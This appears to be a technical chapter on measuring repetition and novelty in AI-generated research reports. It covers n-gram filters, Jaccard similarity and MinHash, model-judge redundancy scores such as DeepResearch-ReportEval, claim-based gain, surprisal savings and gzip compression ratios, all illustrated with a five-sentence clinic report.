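Looking for repeated n-grams catches a sentence that a system has copied into an otherwise new paragraph. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced the language model Gopher, used this to filter web pages. For each n from 5 to 10, the filter calculated the share of a page's characters that lay inside repeated n-grams, counting characters in overlapping n-grams only once. It rejected a page if this share exceeded a limit, which fell from 15% for 5-grams to 10% for 10-grams. It also rejected pages on which more than 30% of the paragraphs were duplicates.

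*FLUX* (2026) uses the same limits five years later. *The German Commons* (2025) allows far more repetition, up to 39% for 5-grams and 37% for 10-grams. The limits are conventions for removing junk from the web, so an evaluator should report the share of repeated text rather than whether a document passed.

In the clinic report, the share is zero for 5-grams. The only repeated 3-gram is "at the clinic", which appears in S1, S3 and S5, so the measure counts a harmless phrase and misses the repetition in S3. Long names cause the same problem in real reports. For example, "the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change" is a 6-gram that a climate report may need thirty times.

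### Near-duplicates and Jaccard similarity

Two passages can share most of their wording without being identical. Jaccard similarity measures this by treating each passage as a set of overlapping n-grams, which engineers often call shingles. For two sets A and B:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The numerator is the number of distinct shingles that appear in both passages, and the denominator is the number that appear in either. The result ranges from 0, when the passages share no shingles, to 1, when they have the same set.

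The table uses three-word shingles to compare S1, "Average waiting time at the clinic fell from 40 to 30 minutes in 2024", with four sentences that might follow it.

| Later sentence | Same hash as S1? | Jaccard similarity | Does it repeat S1's claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 again, word for word | Yes | 12/12 (1.00) | Yes |
| S1 with "2023" instead of "2024" | No | 11/13 (0.85) | No |
| S1 with "dropped" instead of "fell" | No | 9/15 (0.60) | Yes |
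| S3: "In 2024 the waits at the clinic became ten minutes shorter" | No | 1/20 (0.05) | Yes |

The sentence about a different year scores higher than two of the three repetitions, so no threshold gives the right answer for all four.

A similarity threshold also tolerates fewer edits in a short passage than in a long one. A common setting is five-word shingles with a threshold of 0.8. Changing one word in the middle of a 100-word paragraph affects five of its 96 shingles, which leaves a similarity of 0.90. Three such changes, spread out, lower it to 0.73, and the paragraph no longer counts as a duplicate. A 2,000-word web page could have dozens of changes and still count as one. For paragraphs, an evaluator needs shorter shingles or a lower threshold, either of which produces more false alarms.

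*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists three things that can have low Jaccard similarity despite shared content: paraphrases, translations, and short questions inside much longer documents. The third problem can also occur within a report, when a system copies a 50-word passage into a 500-word section. With five-word shingles, the similarity is 46/496, or 0.09. Dividing the number of shared shingles by the number in the shorter passage gives 1, which is a more useful measure here.

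Measuring shared wording gives only a lower bound on repetition. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a collection of Polish texts from before 1918, removed 0.225% of its material as near-duplicates, but notes that two editions of one book can go undetected. A clean transcription and a scan in the old spelling share few word sequences, although a reader would recognise them as the same book.

### How MinHash estimates the similarity

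The 298,102 documents in *Wieszcz-XIX* make about 44 billion pairs to compare. MinHash, a method Andrei Broder published in 1997, avoids most of that work by reducing each document to a short list of numbers.

Suppose a program gives each distinct shingle in two texts a random-looking number and notes the smallest number in each text. The smallest number overall is equally likely to belong to any of the distinct shingles. If it belongs to a shingle that both texts contain, their minimums match, and otherwise they differ. The chance of a match is therefore the number of shared shingles divided by the total number of distinct shingles in the two texts, which is the Jaccard similarity.

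A single match is weak evidence of similarity, so the program repeats the process with, for example, 64 different numberings. The 64 minimums form the text's signature, and the share of positions where two signatures match estimates how similar the texts are. S1 and S3 share one of their 20 three-word shingles, so their signatures should match in about three of the 64 positions.

*SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a collection of Somali web pages, gives the standard error of the estimate as √(J(1 − J)/k), where J is the true similarity and k is the number of numberings. With 64 numberings and a true similarity of 0.5, the standard error is 0.0625, so estimates from about 0.38 to 0.62 would be normal.

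Comparing every signature with every other would still take too long for a large collection. The program instead splits each signature into b bands of r numbers and compares two texts only if they agree on every number in at least one band. This shortcut is a form of locality-sensitive hashing. A pair with similarity s becomes a candidate with probability:

P = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

*RefinedGAW* and *Wieszcz-XIX* both describe their setting as 0.8, but they detect different shares of the pairs at that similarity. *RefinedGAW* uses 14 bands of eight, which gives it about a 5% chance of detecting a pair at a similarity of 0.5, 56% at 0.7, 92% at 0.8 and over 99.9% at 0.9. *Wieszcz-XIX* uses eight bands of eight and detects 77% of pairs at 0.8.

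Candidate pairs also need checking. When *RefinedGAW* compared collections, only 19% to 67% of the candidates that were not exact matches had a true similarity of at least 0.8, depending on the collections. The Beam team therefore calculated the exact Jaccard similarity of every candidate pair. This removes false matches but cannot recover similar pairs that never became candidates.

MinHash is unnecessary for a single report. Two hundred paragraphs make 19,900 pairs, and an ordinary laptop can quickly calculate the exact similarity of each pair. MinHash becomes worthwhile when an evaluator has thousands of reports or wants to search a very large source set for near-copies.

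### Repetition in new wording

Embeddings can connect S3 with S1, but they are sensitive to topic, so they cause many false alarms among paragraphs about the same question. Jia, Kamboj and colleagues (2026), in *Nomad*, used a language model to group their research system's findings by the people, organisations and topics in them. They decided against embedding similarity because it merged different findings that shared vocabulary.

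*Epstein Files Engine* (2026) illustrates how common false alarms can be. This search tool for journalists flags two scanned pages as duplicates if their combined similarity score is at least 0.92. One annotator checked a sample. Of the 547,899 pages flagged with scores between 0.92 and 0.97, an estimated 22.5% were exact duplicates. The developers had set the threshold low to catch as many duplicates as possible, and only 1.4% of the pairs labelled distinct were duplicates. Even so, the tool found between 59% and 83% of the duplicates, depending on how the developers resolved unclear cases. Scanned pages differ from the paragraphs of a report, but embedding matches between paragraphs also need confirming.

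A model judge can provide that confirmation by reading two passages side by side. It may recognise that S3 repeats S1, that the sentence about 2023 does not, and that S4 uses the same facts to reach a conclusion. However, the judge is expensive and inconsistent, and it makes its own mistakes with numbers. It also misses repetition spread across several passages. If a paragraph restates half of one earlier paragraph and half of another, each pair overlaps only partially, even though the later paragraph adds nothing.

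### DeepResearch-ReportEval

*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* introduced the best-documented method of this kind, called DeepResearch-ReportEval. Its developers observe that a model judge often fails to notice subtle redundancy when it reads a complete report, so they make it read two paragraphs at a time:

1. Split the report into paragraphs and set aside the first and last, since introductions and conclusions may reasonably repeat the body.
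2. Form pairs from the remaining paragraphs, up to a maximum of 30 pairs per report.
3. Ask GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to score each pair from 0 (almost everything repeated) to 4 (almost no repetition).
4. Average the scores.

The instructions tell the judge to look for repeated viewpoints, examples, figures or conclusions, whatever the wording. Related topics with different content do not count as repetition, and neither does a paragraph that extends another. In the worked examples given to the judge, two identical paragraphs about teamwork score 0 and two that make the same points in different words score 1, so a complete paraphrase is penalized slightly less than a copy.

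The developers collected reports from four commercial systems on 100 questions in August and September 2025. Length is measured in tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model processes.

| System | Redundancy score (4 = none) | Average length in tokens | Average number of pairs judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 3.71 | 1,245 | 20.4 |
| OpenAI | 3.52 | 6,918 | 25.5 |
| Qwen | 3.50 | 5,467 | 29.3 |
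| Gemini | 3.15 | 9,235 | 29.5 |

Perplexity's reports were the shortest and least repetitive, and Gemini's were the longest and most repetitive. This doesn't show which system repeats itself most at a given length, because a 9,000-token answer has far more room to return to a point than a 1,200-token answer. Perplexity also scored lowest for comprehensiveness. It would be fairer to ask every system for reports of the same length, or to compare only reports of similar length on the same question.

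Three experts scored 120 reports, and the judge's redundancy scores were fairly close to theirs, differing from the experts' average by 0.31 points on average. However, the developers had repeatedly adjusted the judge's instructions to match the experts on those same 120 reports, all of which came from Qwen's system. The figure therefore doesn't measure how well the judge would do on new reports or on another system's style. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the experts' scores varied. If most reports scored near 3.5, a judge that gave every report 3.5 would also have a small average error.

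In a second check, the experts ranked three reports for each question. The framework's rankings matched theirs 61.11% of the time, but those rankings combined redundancy with general quality, so the result is weak evidence of how well the framework measures redundancy alone.

### Nomad's version

Jia and colleagues adapted the method for Nomad, a system that explores a collection of documents without a specific question and writes reports on what it finds. They compare whole sections and exclude more of the text that repeats by design. A program removes the title, the executive summary, any section with a heading such as "Conclusion" or "Key takeaways", sections shorter than 200 characters, and sections in which more than 30% of the words are web addresses. If more than 30 pairs remain, it picks 30 at random. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* gives no rule for choosing its 30. A program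 that took the first 30 pairs in order from a report with 20 eligible paragraphs would compare only the first two paragraphs with later ones.

Besides averaging the scores, Jia and colleagues count the pairs that score 0 or 1, list the worst pairs with the judge's explanations, and examine the distribution of scores. An editor can use the list to decide what to cut, which isn't possible with only an average of 3.5.

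Jia and colleagues rescale the average to run from 0 to 100 and call it distinctness. On two collections, with and without access to the documents, their system, Nomad, scored from 57 to 64. OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored from 70 to 73 and the open-source GPT Researcher from 72 to 86. Jia and colleagues acknowledge Nomad's lower scores as a weakness. The scores are not comparable with those from DeepResearch-ReportEval, because two long sections are more likely to overlap somewhere than two paragraphs are.

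Nomad's reports differed from one another much more than the other systems' reports did, even though each contained more repetition. Repetition should therefore be measured separately within a document and across a collection. General quality can also improve while redundancy gets worse. When Jia and colleagues replaced the model that investigates the documents with the stronger GPT-5, a model judge's overall quality score rose in all four settings, by 1.4 to 9.5 points, while distinctness fell in each, by 3.5 to 6.6 points.

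### Why the average hides repetition

Suppose a report consists of 10 distinct paragraphs that each appear twice, so half of it is redundant. Its 20 paragraphs form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, of which only 10 consist of a paragraph and its copy. If those 10 pairs score 0 and the other 180 score 4, the average is 720/190, or 3.79 out of 4, which is better than the score of any of the four commercial systems.

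The average is high because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of paragraphs. In a 20-paragraph report, a paragraph with one copy forms one pair with that copy and 18 pairs with different paragraphs. The table shows four reports in which half the paragraphs are word-for-word copies of earlier paragraphs.

| Report | Share of paragraphs that repeat an earlier one | Average over all pairs |
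|---|---|---|
| 6 paragraphs: 3 distinct, each appearing twice | 50% | 3.20 |
| 20 paragraphs: 10 distinct, each appearing twice | 50% | 3.79 |
| 40 paragraphs: 20 distinct, each appearing twice | 50% | 3.90 |
| 20 paragraphs: 1 appearing eleven times, 9 appearing once | 50% | 2.84 |

The longer report gets a better score for the same share of redundancy. One point made eleven times also worsens the average far more than ten points made twice, although a reader could skip ten paragraphs in either case. In reports of that length, Gemini's 3.15 is therefore more likely to reflect slight overlap between many pairs, or a few recurring themes, than a few copied paragraphs in otherwise varied reports.

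Looking at the distribution of scores helps with part of this problem. A report with 40 pairs that score 3 and 150 that score 4 also averages 3.79, but it has only mild overlap, while the report with ten copied paragraphs needs to be cut in half. Counting the pairs that score 0 or 1 distinguishes the two reports, provided that the judge has seen every pair.

With a limit of 30, it has not. The chance that 30 randomly chosen pairs include none of the 10 duplicates is:

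(160/190) × (159/189) × … × (151/181) ≈ 0.17

The half-redundant report would get a perfect 4 about one time in six. With 40 paragraphs, 20 of the 780 pairs are duplicates, and the chance of missing all of them rises to about 45%.

A better measure is the share of paragraphs whose content has already appeared. The evaluator reads the report in order and marks each paragraph if an earlier one already contains all of its content. Dividing the number of marked paragraphs by the total gives 50% for every report in the table. Web-page filters have measured exact duplicates in a similar way since the Gopher filter, and a model judge can also detect paraphrases.

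To limit the number of comparisons, the evaluator can use embeddings to find the three earlier paragraphs most similar to each paragraph, where repetition is likely, and show only those to the judge. A 20-paragraph report then takes 54 comparisons instead of the 190 needed to check every pair.

False alarms affect the share more than the average, because one wrong verdict is enough to mark a paragraph. If the judge wrongly reported full repetition in 2% of comparisons, independently of one another, a paragraph with 19 predecessors would have about a 32% chance of being falsely marked. With a shortlist of three, the chance is about 6%, although the judge will probably make more mistakes on similar paragraphs. Having a person read the marked paragraphs is worthwhile and takes much less work than reading every pair.

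### Useful recurrence and padding

The share also depends on the unit of text. In the clinic report, one of the five sentences (20%), S3, repeats an earlier one, and it contains 11 of the report's 62 words (18%). The share rises to three in seven (43%) when counting atomic claims, because S4 also restates the fall in waits and the rise in visits as percentages. S3 is padding, but S4 repeats the two facts to draw a conclusion from them. A measure that penalised both equally would discourage writers from reminding readers of the evidence for a claim.

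Summaries are the easiest kind of useful repetition to handle because they usually appear in predictable places. Both DeepResearch-ReportEval and Nomad leave them out, but their rules are crude. An introduction may run to three paragraphs, and Nomad's list of headings could miss a conclusion called "Where this leaves the clinic". Excluding these parts also leaves any padding inside them unmeasured. A summary should repeat the body once, but a report with an executive summary, a list of key findings and a conclusion may repeat it three times.

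Whether a passage adds detail depends on which passage comes first. S1, for example, would add detail if it followed S3. Jaccard similarity gives the same score in either order, and the 0–4 scale doesn't score the two directions separately, so detecting added detail requires an entailment test.

Reused examples are harder to judge. The instructions in DeepResearch-ReportEval say that using one example to explain two different concepts is not repetition. But in one of the worked examples, a pair of paragraphs loses a point for using the Boston Marathon to discuss physical endurance and mental resilience. A report that follows one case study throughout could lose a point on nearly every pair and score near 3, even with no padding.

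Jia and colleagues print an outline that could lead to both useful repetition and padding. It plans six sections for Nomad's report on jobs in health and care, all of which must advance a single argument. The plans for three sections include a worldwide shortage of 11 million health workers: the opening text, a table of evidence, and a projection of what filling the gap would achieve. The projection needs the figure to calculate something new. The table mostly gathers figures for reference, so repeating this one there is reasonable, but a paragraph below the table describing the shortage again would be padding.

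## Measuring what each section adds

To measure how a report's content builds up, an evaluator works through it in order and estimates what each section adds for someone who has read everything before it. This can detect a report that presents nearly all its content in three sections and spends the next seven repeating it. Comparing passages in pairs helps an editor decide what to cut, but it doesn't show this buildup. One method of estimating what a section adds counts claims, and the other uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to the text.

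### A running total of new claims

The evaluator extracts the atomic claims and takes them in order of appearance. A claim counts towards its section's gain if the sources support it and no earlier claim entails it. The evaluator then plots the running total of the gains against the number of words so far. The line rises where the document adds new supported content and stays flat through repetition, scaffold and invention.

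The table treats each sentence of the clinic report as a section. The last column also excludes any claim that a single source entails.

| Section | New supported claims | Gain | Running total | Gain beyond the sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | c1 (waits fell from 40 to 30 minutes) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S2 | c2 (visits rose from 200 to 260) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| S3 | None | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| S4 | c6 (lower demand does not explain the fall) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
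| S5 | None | 0 | 3 | 0 |

*NovAScore* uses a similar procedure on news. A language model splits each article into short content units, and for each unit a program retrieves up to five of the most similar units from a bank built from earlier articles. The program joins the retrieved units into one text, and the unit counts as new if that text does not entail it. An evaluator could apply this to a single report by adding each section's claims to the bank after scoring them. However, joining c1 and c2 would stop the synthesis in S4 from counting as new, so the evaluator should test each new claim against one earlier claim at a time.

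Two people labelled the units from 32 news articles as new or old. The entailment check matched their labels 94% of the time, compared with 91% for a check based on questions and answers and 83% for one based on embeddings. Weighting the two labels equally lowered the entailment check's score to 0.84 out of 1, which suggests it did worse on the rarer label. For whole articles in two larger collections, the scores correlated only moderately with human judgments (0.63 and 0.48).

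### Maximal marginal relevance, TREC and update summaries

Search researchers had the same idea long before language models could write reports. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed maximal marginal relevance, a rule for choosing the next passage to show. For a candidate passage D, the rule calculates:

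MMR(D) = λ × sim(D, query) − (1 − λ) × max sim(D, D′)

Here sim is a similarity score, D′ stands for each passage already chosen, and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight of relevance relative to novelty. The program picks the passage with the highest value, then repeats the calculation. It can therefore pass over a relevant passage because it has already chosen a near-copy. The rule compares passages one pair at a time, which is right for S4, but because it relies on similarity, it may still penalise a new conclusion on a familiar topic.

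The TREC Novelty track turned the idea into a test. The 2002 pilot ordered documents by relevance. Soboroff and Harman (2003) explain in *Overview of the TREC 2003 Novelty Track* that the organisers switched to chronological order for 2003 because early news articles tend to give the background in full and later ones shorten it. Assessors marked a median of 66% of the relevant sentences as new. When the organisers gave systems the relevant sentences, a program that labelled all of them new scored 0.774 out of 1 on a combination of precision and recall. The best systems scored higher, but the result shows that it is easy to score well when most of the text is new. Tests of a gain measure should therefore include this trivial program for comparison.

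Update summarisation asked systems to write the new material instead of selecting sentences. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a version of the task in 2008. *TAC 2008 Update Summary Task* (NIST, 2008) describes a user who follows a news story and is bothered that most articles repeat the same information. *Overview of the TAC 2008 Update Summarization Task* (Dang and Owczarzak, 2008) describes 48 topics with 20 articles each. A system summarised the first ten articles in 100 words, then wrote another 100 words on the next ten for a reader who already knew the first set. A section of a report has much the same job, except that the earlier text comes from the same writer.

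### How order changes the credit

TREC's organisers could use chronological order, but the writer of a report chooses the order, and that choice affects the gains. Suppose S3 ("ten minutes shorter") comes before S1. S3 now gains 1 because no earlier claim entails it. S1 still gains 1 because a fall of ten minutes does not entail a fall from 40 to 30. The gains in the new order are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the total rises from three to four with the same five sentences. Moving S4 to the front instead gives it a gain of 3, because its two percentages are then new, and raises the total to five.

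An executive summary at the start of a report has the same effect. The main findings are credited to the summary, so the sections that establish them seem to add only detail. The evaluator can leave the summary out or score it last.

Replacing earlier claims fixes the inflated total. *CIG* (Chen, Lau and Frermann, 2026) keeps a running memory of the claims in a conversation. Each new claim adds an entry, updates an existing one or changes nothing. With S3 first, S1 would update S3's entry to the fuller version, and the clinic report would end with three entries again. *CIG* updates only the most similar entry, but in a report a new claim should replace every earlier claim it entails. *CIG* also lets a contradiction overwrite the old claim, which suits a speaker who has changed their mind but would hide an inconsistency in a report.

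Another option is to remove one section at a time and count its supported claims that no remaining claim entails. This gives S1 to S5 the values 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0, whatever order the sections are in. As with duplicate sources, though, two identical sections would each score zero.

A finer measure would give partial credit. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) defines a claim's information by how far it narrows down the things it could be describing. Suppose 50 clinics out of 1,000 cut their waits by ten minutes, and five of those went from 40 minutes to 30. If S3 comes first, it narrows 1,000 clinics to 50, which adds log₂(1,000/50), or 4.3 bits. S1 then narrows 50 to five, adding another 3.3 bits. If S1 comes first, it adds all 7.6 bits and S3 adds nothing. The total no longer depends on the order, though the division of credit still does. These counts are rarely known, but a language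 model can supply probabilities for the text itself.

### Surprisal and the saving from earlier text

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The surprisal of the token that does come next is −log₂ of its probability. A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has ten bits. Adding up the tokens gives the surprisal of a whole section:

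Surprisal = −log₂ p(section | earlier text)

The evaluator runs the model on the section twice, once alone and once after the earlier text, and subtracts:

Saving = −log₂ p(section) − [−log₂ p(section | earlier text)]

A large saving means the earlier text made the section much easier to predict. The figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation for the clinic report.

| Section | Surprisal alone | Surprisal after earlier text | Saving | Saving as a share |
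|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 (repetition) | 60 bits | 33 bits | 27 bits | 45% |
| S4 (synthesis) | 110 bits | 77 bits | 33 bits | 30% |
| S5 (unsupported claim) | 50 bits | 45 bits | 5 bits | 10% |

The saving is largest for the repetition as a share, as expected, but larger for the synthesis in bits, since the synthesis is a longer sentence that reuses the same facts. The invention looks newest by both measures.

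To measure what a section adds beyond its sources, the evaluator adds the sources to the context and calculates −log₂ p(section | sources, earlier text). S2 would then have very low surprisal, because a model can easily predict a sentence it has just read. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) uses the same design for a different purpose, computing an utterance's surprisal with no context, with the preceding discourse, or with an image.

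The saving is the same whichever passage comes first, whereas entailment can hold in only one direction. For two passages A and B, the saving equals log₂ [p(A, B) / (p(A) × p(B))], and swapping A and B doesn't change this value. S1 after S3 should therefore show the same saving as S3 after S1, even though S1 adds the starting and finishing levels to S3 and S3 adds nothing to S1. That difference appears only in the surprisal that remains. Savings measured with language models are only approximately symmetric, because the models learn from text in its usual order.

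Other measures of surprise can give different totals when the order changes. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) compared the topics of each book Charles Darwin read with those of the books before it. Cumulative surprise was higher in the order he read them than in the order they were published.

### Surprise without substance

Spelling mistakes, odd phrasing and random facts all raise surprisal. A random nine-digit serial number carries about 30 bits, whether or not anyone needs it. The result of a drug trial may carry one bit, if "works" and "does not work" seemed equally likely, yet it may be the most important content in the report. A well-argued conclusion, such as "so lower demand cannot explain the shorter waits", can carry even less, because the figures before it make it easier to predict, both for readers and for a good model.

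In *Calibrated Surprise*, Zou and Xu (2026) calculated the saving for 20 passages of fiction and for worse versions of the same passages, in which a professional writer on their team had replaced specific choices, such as a character's believable reaction, with stock ones. The saving averaged 0.689 bits per token for the originals and 0.320 for the worse versions, and it was larger for the original in every pair. Zou and Xu therefore treat a large saving as a sign of quality, because it shows that a passage fits what came before.

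Their data also show a problem with using surprisal to measure gain. In 14 of the 20 pairs, the worse version had the higher surprisal after the earlier text, so an evaluator who equated surprisal with new content would have preferred it. The sample is small, the team made the worse versions itself, and the texts are fiction rather than research reports. But the results still show that a large saving can come from coherence as well as repetition, so the evaluator has to read the section to find out which caused it.

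### The scoring model and section length

Some saving is normal even in text that repeats nothing. Verma, Tomlin and Klein (2023), in *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*, used GPT-2 to measure surprisal over the first 500 tokens of news articles. The average per word dropped sharply at first, then changed differently in each collection. Giving the model the headline made the first words much easier to predict but helped very little after 100 words. An opening section is therefore at a disadvantage in the saving calculation, because the model has no earlier text to use in predicting it, whereas for every later section the model already has the subject, the names and the style.

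A control can remove part of this effect. The evaluator measures the saving from the report's own earlier sections, then repeats the calculation with text of the same length from another report on the same topic. If the two savings are similar, knowledge of the topic probably accounts for most of the result. A much larger saving from the report's own text is a reason to look for repetition, although it could also occur because the section continues an earlier argument.

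The result also depends on the model. In the experiments by Verma and colleagues, larger models predicted the text better, and so did models with extra training on similar articles. A model may also have seen the text before, so they included news published after GPT-2's training. The amount of context is another setting to report. *Expect the Unexpected?* (2026) used a window of 1,024 tokens, which is too short to detect that section 8 of a long document repeats section 2. There is no natural limit for a longer window, since *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) found predictive information in earlier text as far back as the researchers could measure.

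Longer sections tend to have higher total surprisal, while terse writing scores higher on surprisal per word. When *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) had a language model shorten solutions to mathematics problems, phrases such as "Let us consider" disappeared and the bits per character nearly doubled. The total number of bits still fell by roughly 40%, because the new versions were much shorter. An evaluator should report both total surprisal and surprisal per word, and avoid comparing a 100-word section with a 2,000-word one.

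### Evidence from generated text and from readers

Recent studies of generated text come close to measuring what each section adds to the ones before it, but they mostly compare wording. *Towards Green Text Generation* (2026) measured the share of four-token sequences that had already occurred in the same text, using 100 generated texts for each of three tasks. The share averaged 12.1% for legal text, 21.2% for medical text and 29.6% for general text. This measure doesn't count paraphrase as repetition, and the share tends to rise with text length.

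*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) kept a running count of distinct words. The count grew more slowly in *The Inner Life of an AI*, a model-written book, than in the autobiography *The Education of Henry Adams*. This growth slows in nearly all writing, though, because a writer gradually uses up the common words. In Samuel Beckett's *Lessness*, an extreme case, the second half adds no new words. A text can keep making new claims while adding few new words, so a flattening count is poor evidence that sections are empty.

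Wang and colleagues (2025) come closer to keeping a running total of claims. They extract claims from each section of a generated survey, remove duplicates in batches of 300, and then merge the batches. Their formula identifies the section each remaining claim came from, so the same data could show how many claims each section contributes. However, their density measure combines the sections into one ratio.

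None of these studies tests whether readers of a long generated report learn more from the sections with higher scores. The nearest evidence comes from a study of conversation, in which Chen and colleagues took 80 segments from televised debates and community meetings and had people rate, from 1 to 4, how far each contribution advanced the group's understanding. The table shows how closely several measures matched the average ratings.

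| Measure of each contribution | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| Relevant changes to the memory of claims | 0.726 |
| Number of claims extracted | 0.713 |
| Length in tokens | 0.697 |
| Total surprisal | 0.678 |
| Number of new words | 0.601 |

Tracking claims worked best, but length alone did nearly as well. These correlations may not hold for generated reports, which can be long because of padding, whereas people who speak for longer in a live discussion may have more to contribute. The raters also saw a summary drawn from the same memory of claims, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge may have favoured the measures based on it.

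Surprisal has been more successful at predicting how people read. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) found that Spanish readers spent longer on surprising words, and that the effect was stronger when the model had the full passage (0.087 in standardised units) than when it had only the previous three words (0.050). However, reading time reflects effort, and a badly written sentence can also take effort to read. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) found moderate correlations between surprisal and people's judgments of how novel metaphors were.

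Chen and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the ratings from scores for individual claims. Averaging the scores of the two best claims in a contribution worked better than averaging all the scores. A section with one important conclusion may therefore impress readers more than a section with ten minor facts, even though it adds only a tenth as much to the running total.

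## Compression ratios and token counts by origin

Surprisal depends on the language model that calculates it. A file compressor such as gzip gives a cruder estimate of repetition, but it runs in a fraction of a second and needs no training. gzip shrinks a file without losing any of its contents, and the more a text repeats itself, the more gzip can shrink it.

*DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3* (Deutsch, 1996) describes the DEFLATE compression method. The program reads the text from the beginning and replaces each string it has already read with a reference, a pair of numbers that gives how many characters to copy (from 3 to 258) and how far back to find them (up to 32,768 characters). It then assigns short codes to common characters and references and longer codes to rare ones, and stores a table of these codes before each block of text.

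Suppose an evaluator puts the two clinic sources before the five-sentence report and compresses everything together. S2 repeats all 51 characters of Source B, about 120 characters after the original. Those characters take 408 bits as plain text, but a reference to them takes only 20 bits with the predefined codes in Deutsch's specification. S3 compresses much less. Its longest match with the earlier text is "at the clinic", 15 characters with the surrounding spaces, so gzip can replace only fragments of the sentence.

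### Two ways to write the ratio

The compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size, so a higher value means more repetition. English text usually has a ratio of 2.5 to 3, according to Deutsch. In many papers, the ratio is instead the compressed size divided by the original size, and some give the percentage saved. A 300 KB file that shrinks to 100 KB can therefore have a published value of 3, 0.33 or 67%.

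Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues (2025), in *CurLL*, measure the diversity of machine-written training texts based on school curricula by dividing compressed size by original size. Their values run from 31% to 36%, which correspond to ratios of about 3.2 to 2.8 when original size is divided by compressed size. Shaib and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, define the ratio as compressed size over original size in their introduction, but their formula divides original size by compressed size. All their published scores are above 1, so they evidently used the formula. Checking whether scores are above 1 works for most papers, because gzip rarely makes a text larger unless it is very short.

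### What a document adds to its sources

An evaluator can also use gzip to compare a document with its sources. If C stands for compressed size, the amount the document adds is:

C(sources + document) − C(sources)

Suppose gzip compresses the sources to 6,000 bytes, and the sources followed by the document to 7,200, so the document adds 1,200 bytes. If the document compresses to 3,000 bytes on its own, about 40% of its compressed size is material that gzip couldn't match to the sources.

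*An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) illustrates how shared text adds less to the compressed size. The string "ababa" compresses to four bytes. Adding "babab" raises the total to five because the compressor can reuse the pattern in "ababa", while adding "abcefg" raises it to eight. These sizes are only illustrative, since even the smallest gzip file is larger than eight bytes.

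The subtraction approximates conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that could produce the document with the sources as input. No program can calculate this length exactly. A compressor gives a usable estimate only if it finds what the document shares with the sources.

*Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part II* (2010) questions the subtraction's assumption that the compressor finishes the first text before starting the second. This is less of a problem for gzip, which reads in order, although one table of codes may cover the end of the sources and the start of the document. *Clustering by compression* points out that a real compressor can give different sizes when the same two texts are joined in the opposite order, so the sources should always come first.

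A more serious limitation is that gzip matches only identical strings, so it has the same weaknesses as the measures of shared wording. It would treat paraphrase, synthesis and invention all as mostly new, and reversing a finding in a copied sentence would add only a few bytes.

A better program can predict much of the text that gzip fails to compress. Hurwitz and colleagues report that gzip reduces one gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 323 MB, while the leading program in a public contest reduces it to about 97 MB. A language model can also serve as a compressor, and it might predict a paraphrase more easily when given the original first. But Hurwitz and colleagues warn that language models give unpredictable results in practice when researchers use joined texts to measure similarity. They suggest this is because two unrelated texts placed end to end don't resemble the model's training data.

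### The 32 KB window

gzip can refer back only 32 KB, or roughly 5,000 English words. If the last section of a 10,000-word report copied the first word for word, gzip would not detect the repetition, because the original would be too far back.

The window is an even bigger problem for the conditional form. The sources in the earlier cost example total 400,000 words. When gzip reaches the start of the report, it can refer back to only the last 5,000 of those words, a little over 1%, so a report copied entirely from sources outside the window would look new.

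A simple test of a compressor is to compress the document followed by itself. The second copy should add almost nothing to the compressed size. *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) requires this of a well-behaved compressor, and gives the maximum usable length of each text as 32 KB for gzip, 450 KB for bzip2, and unlimited for PPMZ. A 60 KB report would fail the test with gzip, since each passage in the second copy would lie 60 KB after its original.

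*Information Distance* (2012) reports a test that used compressors to compare mitochondrial DNA sequences with themselves. Identical texts should have a distance close to 0, but gzip gave distances between 0.5 and 1, while PPMZ gave 0.002 to 0.006. gzip performed well on books in the same line of research, so a compressor that fails on one kind of data may still work on another.

An evaluator can switch to a compressor with a larger window or move related passages closer together. Hurwitz and colleagues describe malware researchers who rearranged pieces of two large files so that similar parts fell within the window. For a report, the evaluator could place each section directly after the source passages that most resemble it, but choosing the wrong passages would make copied text look new.

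### Short texts and differences in length

Short texts compress badly whatever they contain. gzip adds identifying information to every file, so an empty file named "hello" becomes 26 bytes, nearly half the length of S3. Part of this fixed overhead cancels out in the conditional form, because it appears in both compressed sizes. The table of codes also takes up a larger share of a short file, and gzip has little earlier text to match the opening sentences against.

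Compression ratios tend to rise with length even when the style stays the same. Shaib and colleagues measured this on 500 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and on summaries by journalists and six language models. They joined all the texts of each kind into one file before compressing it, then repeated the test after cutting the texts to the length of the shortest.

| Texts | Average length in words | Ratio at full length | Ratio at equal length |
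|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 452 | 2.62 | 2.27 |
| Journalists' summaries | 52 | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4 summaries | 55 | 2.36 | 2.29 |
| Mistral summaries | 115 | 2.50 | 2.32 |
| StableLM summaries | 133 | 2.72 | 2.39 |
| Llama-2 summaries | 107 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

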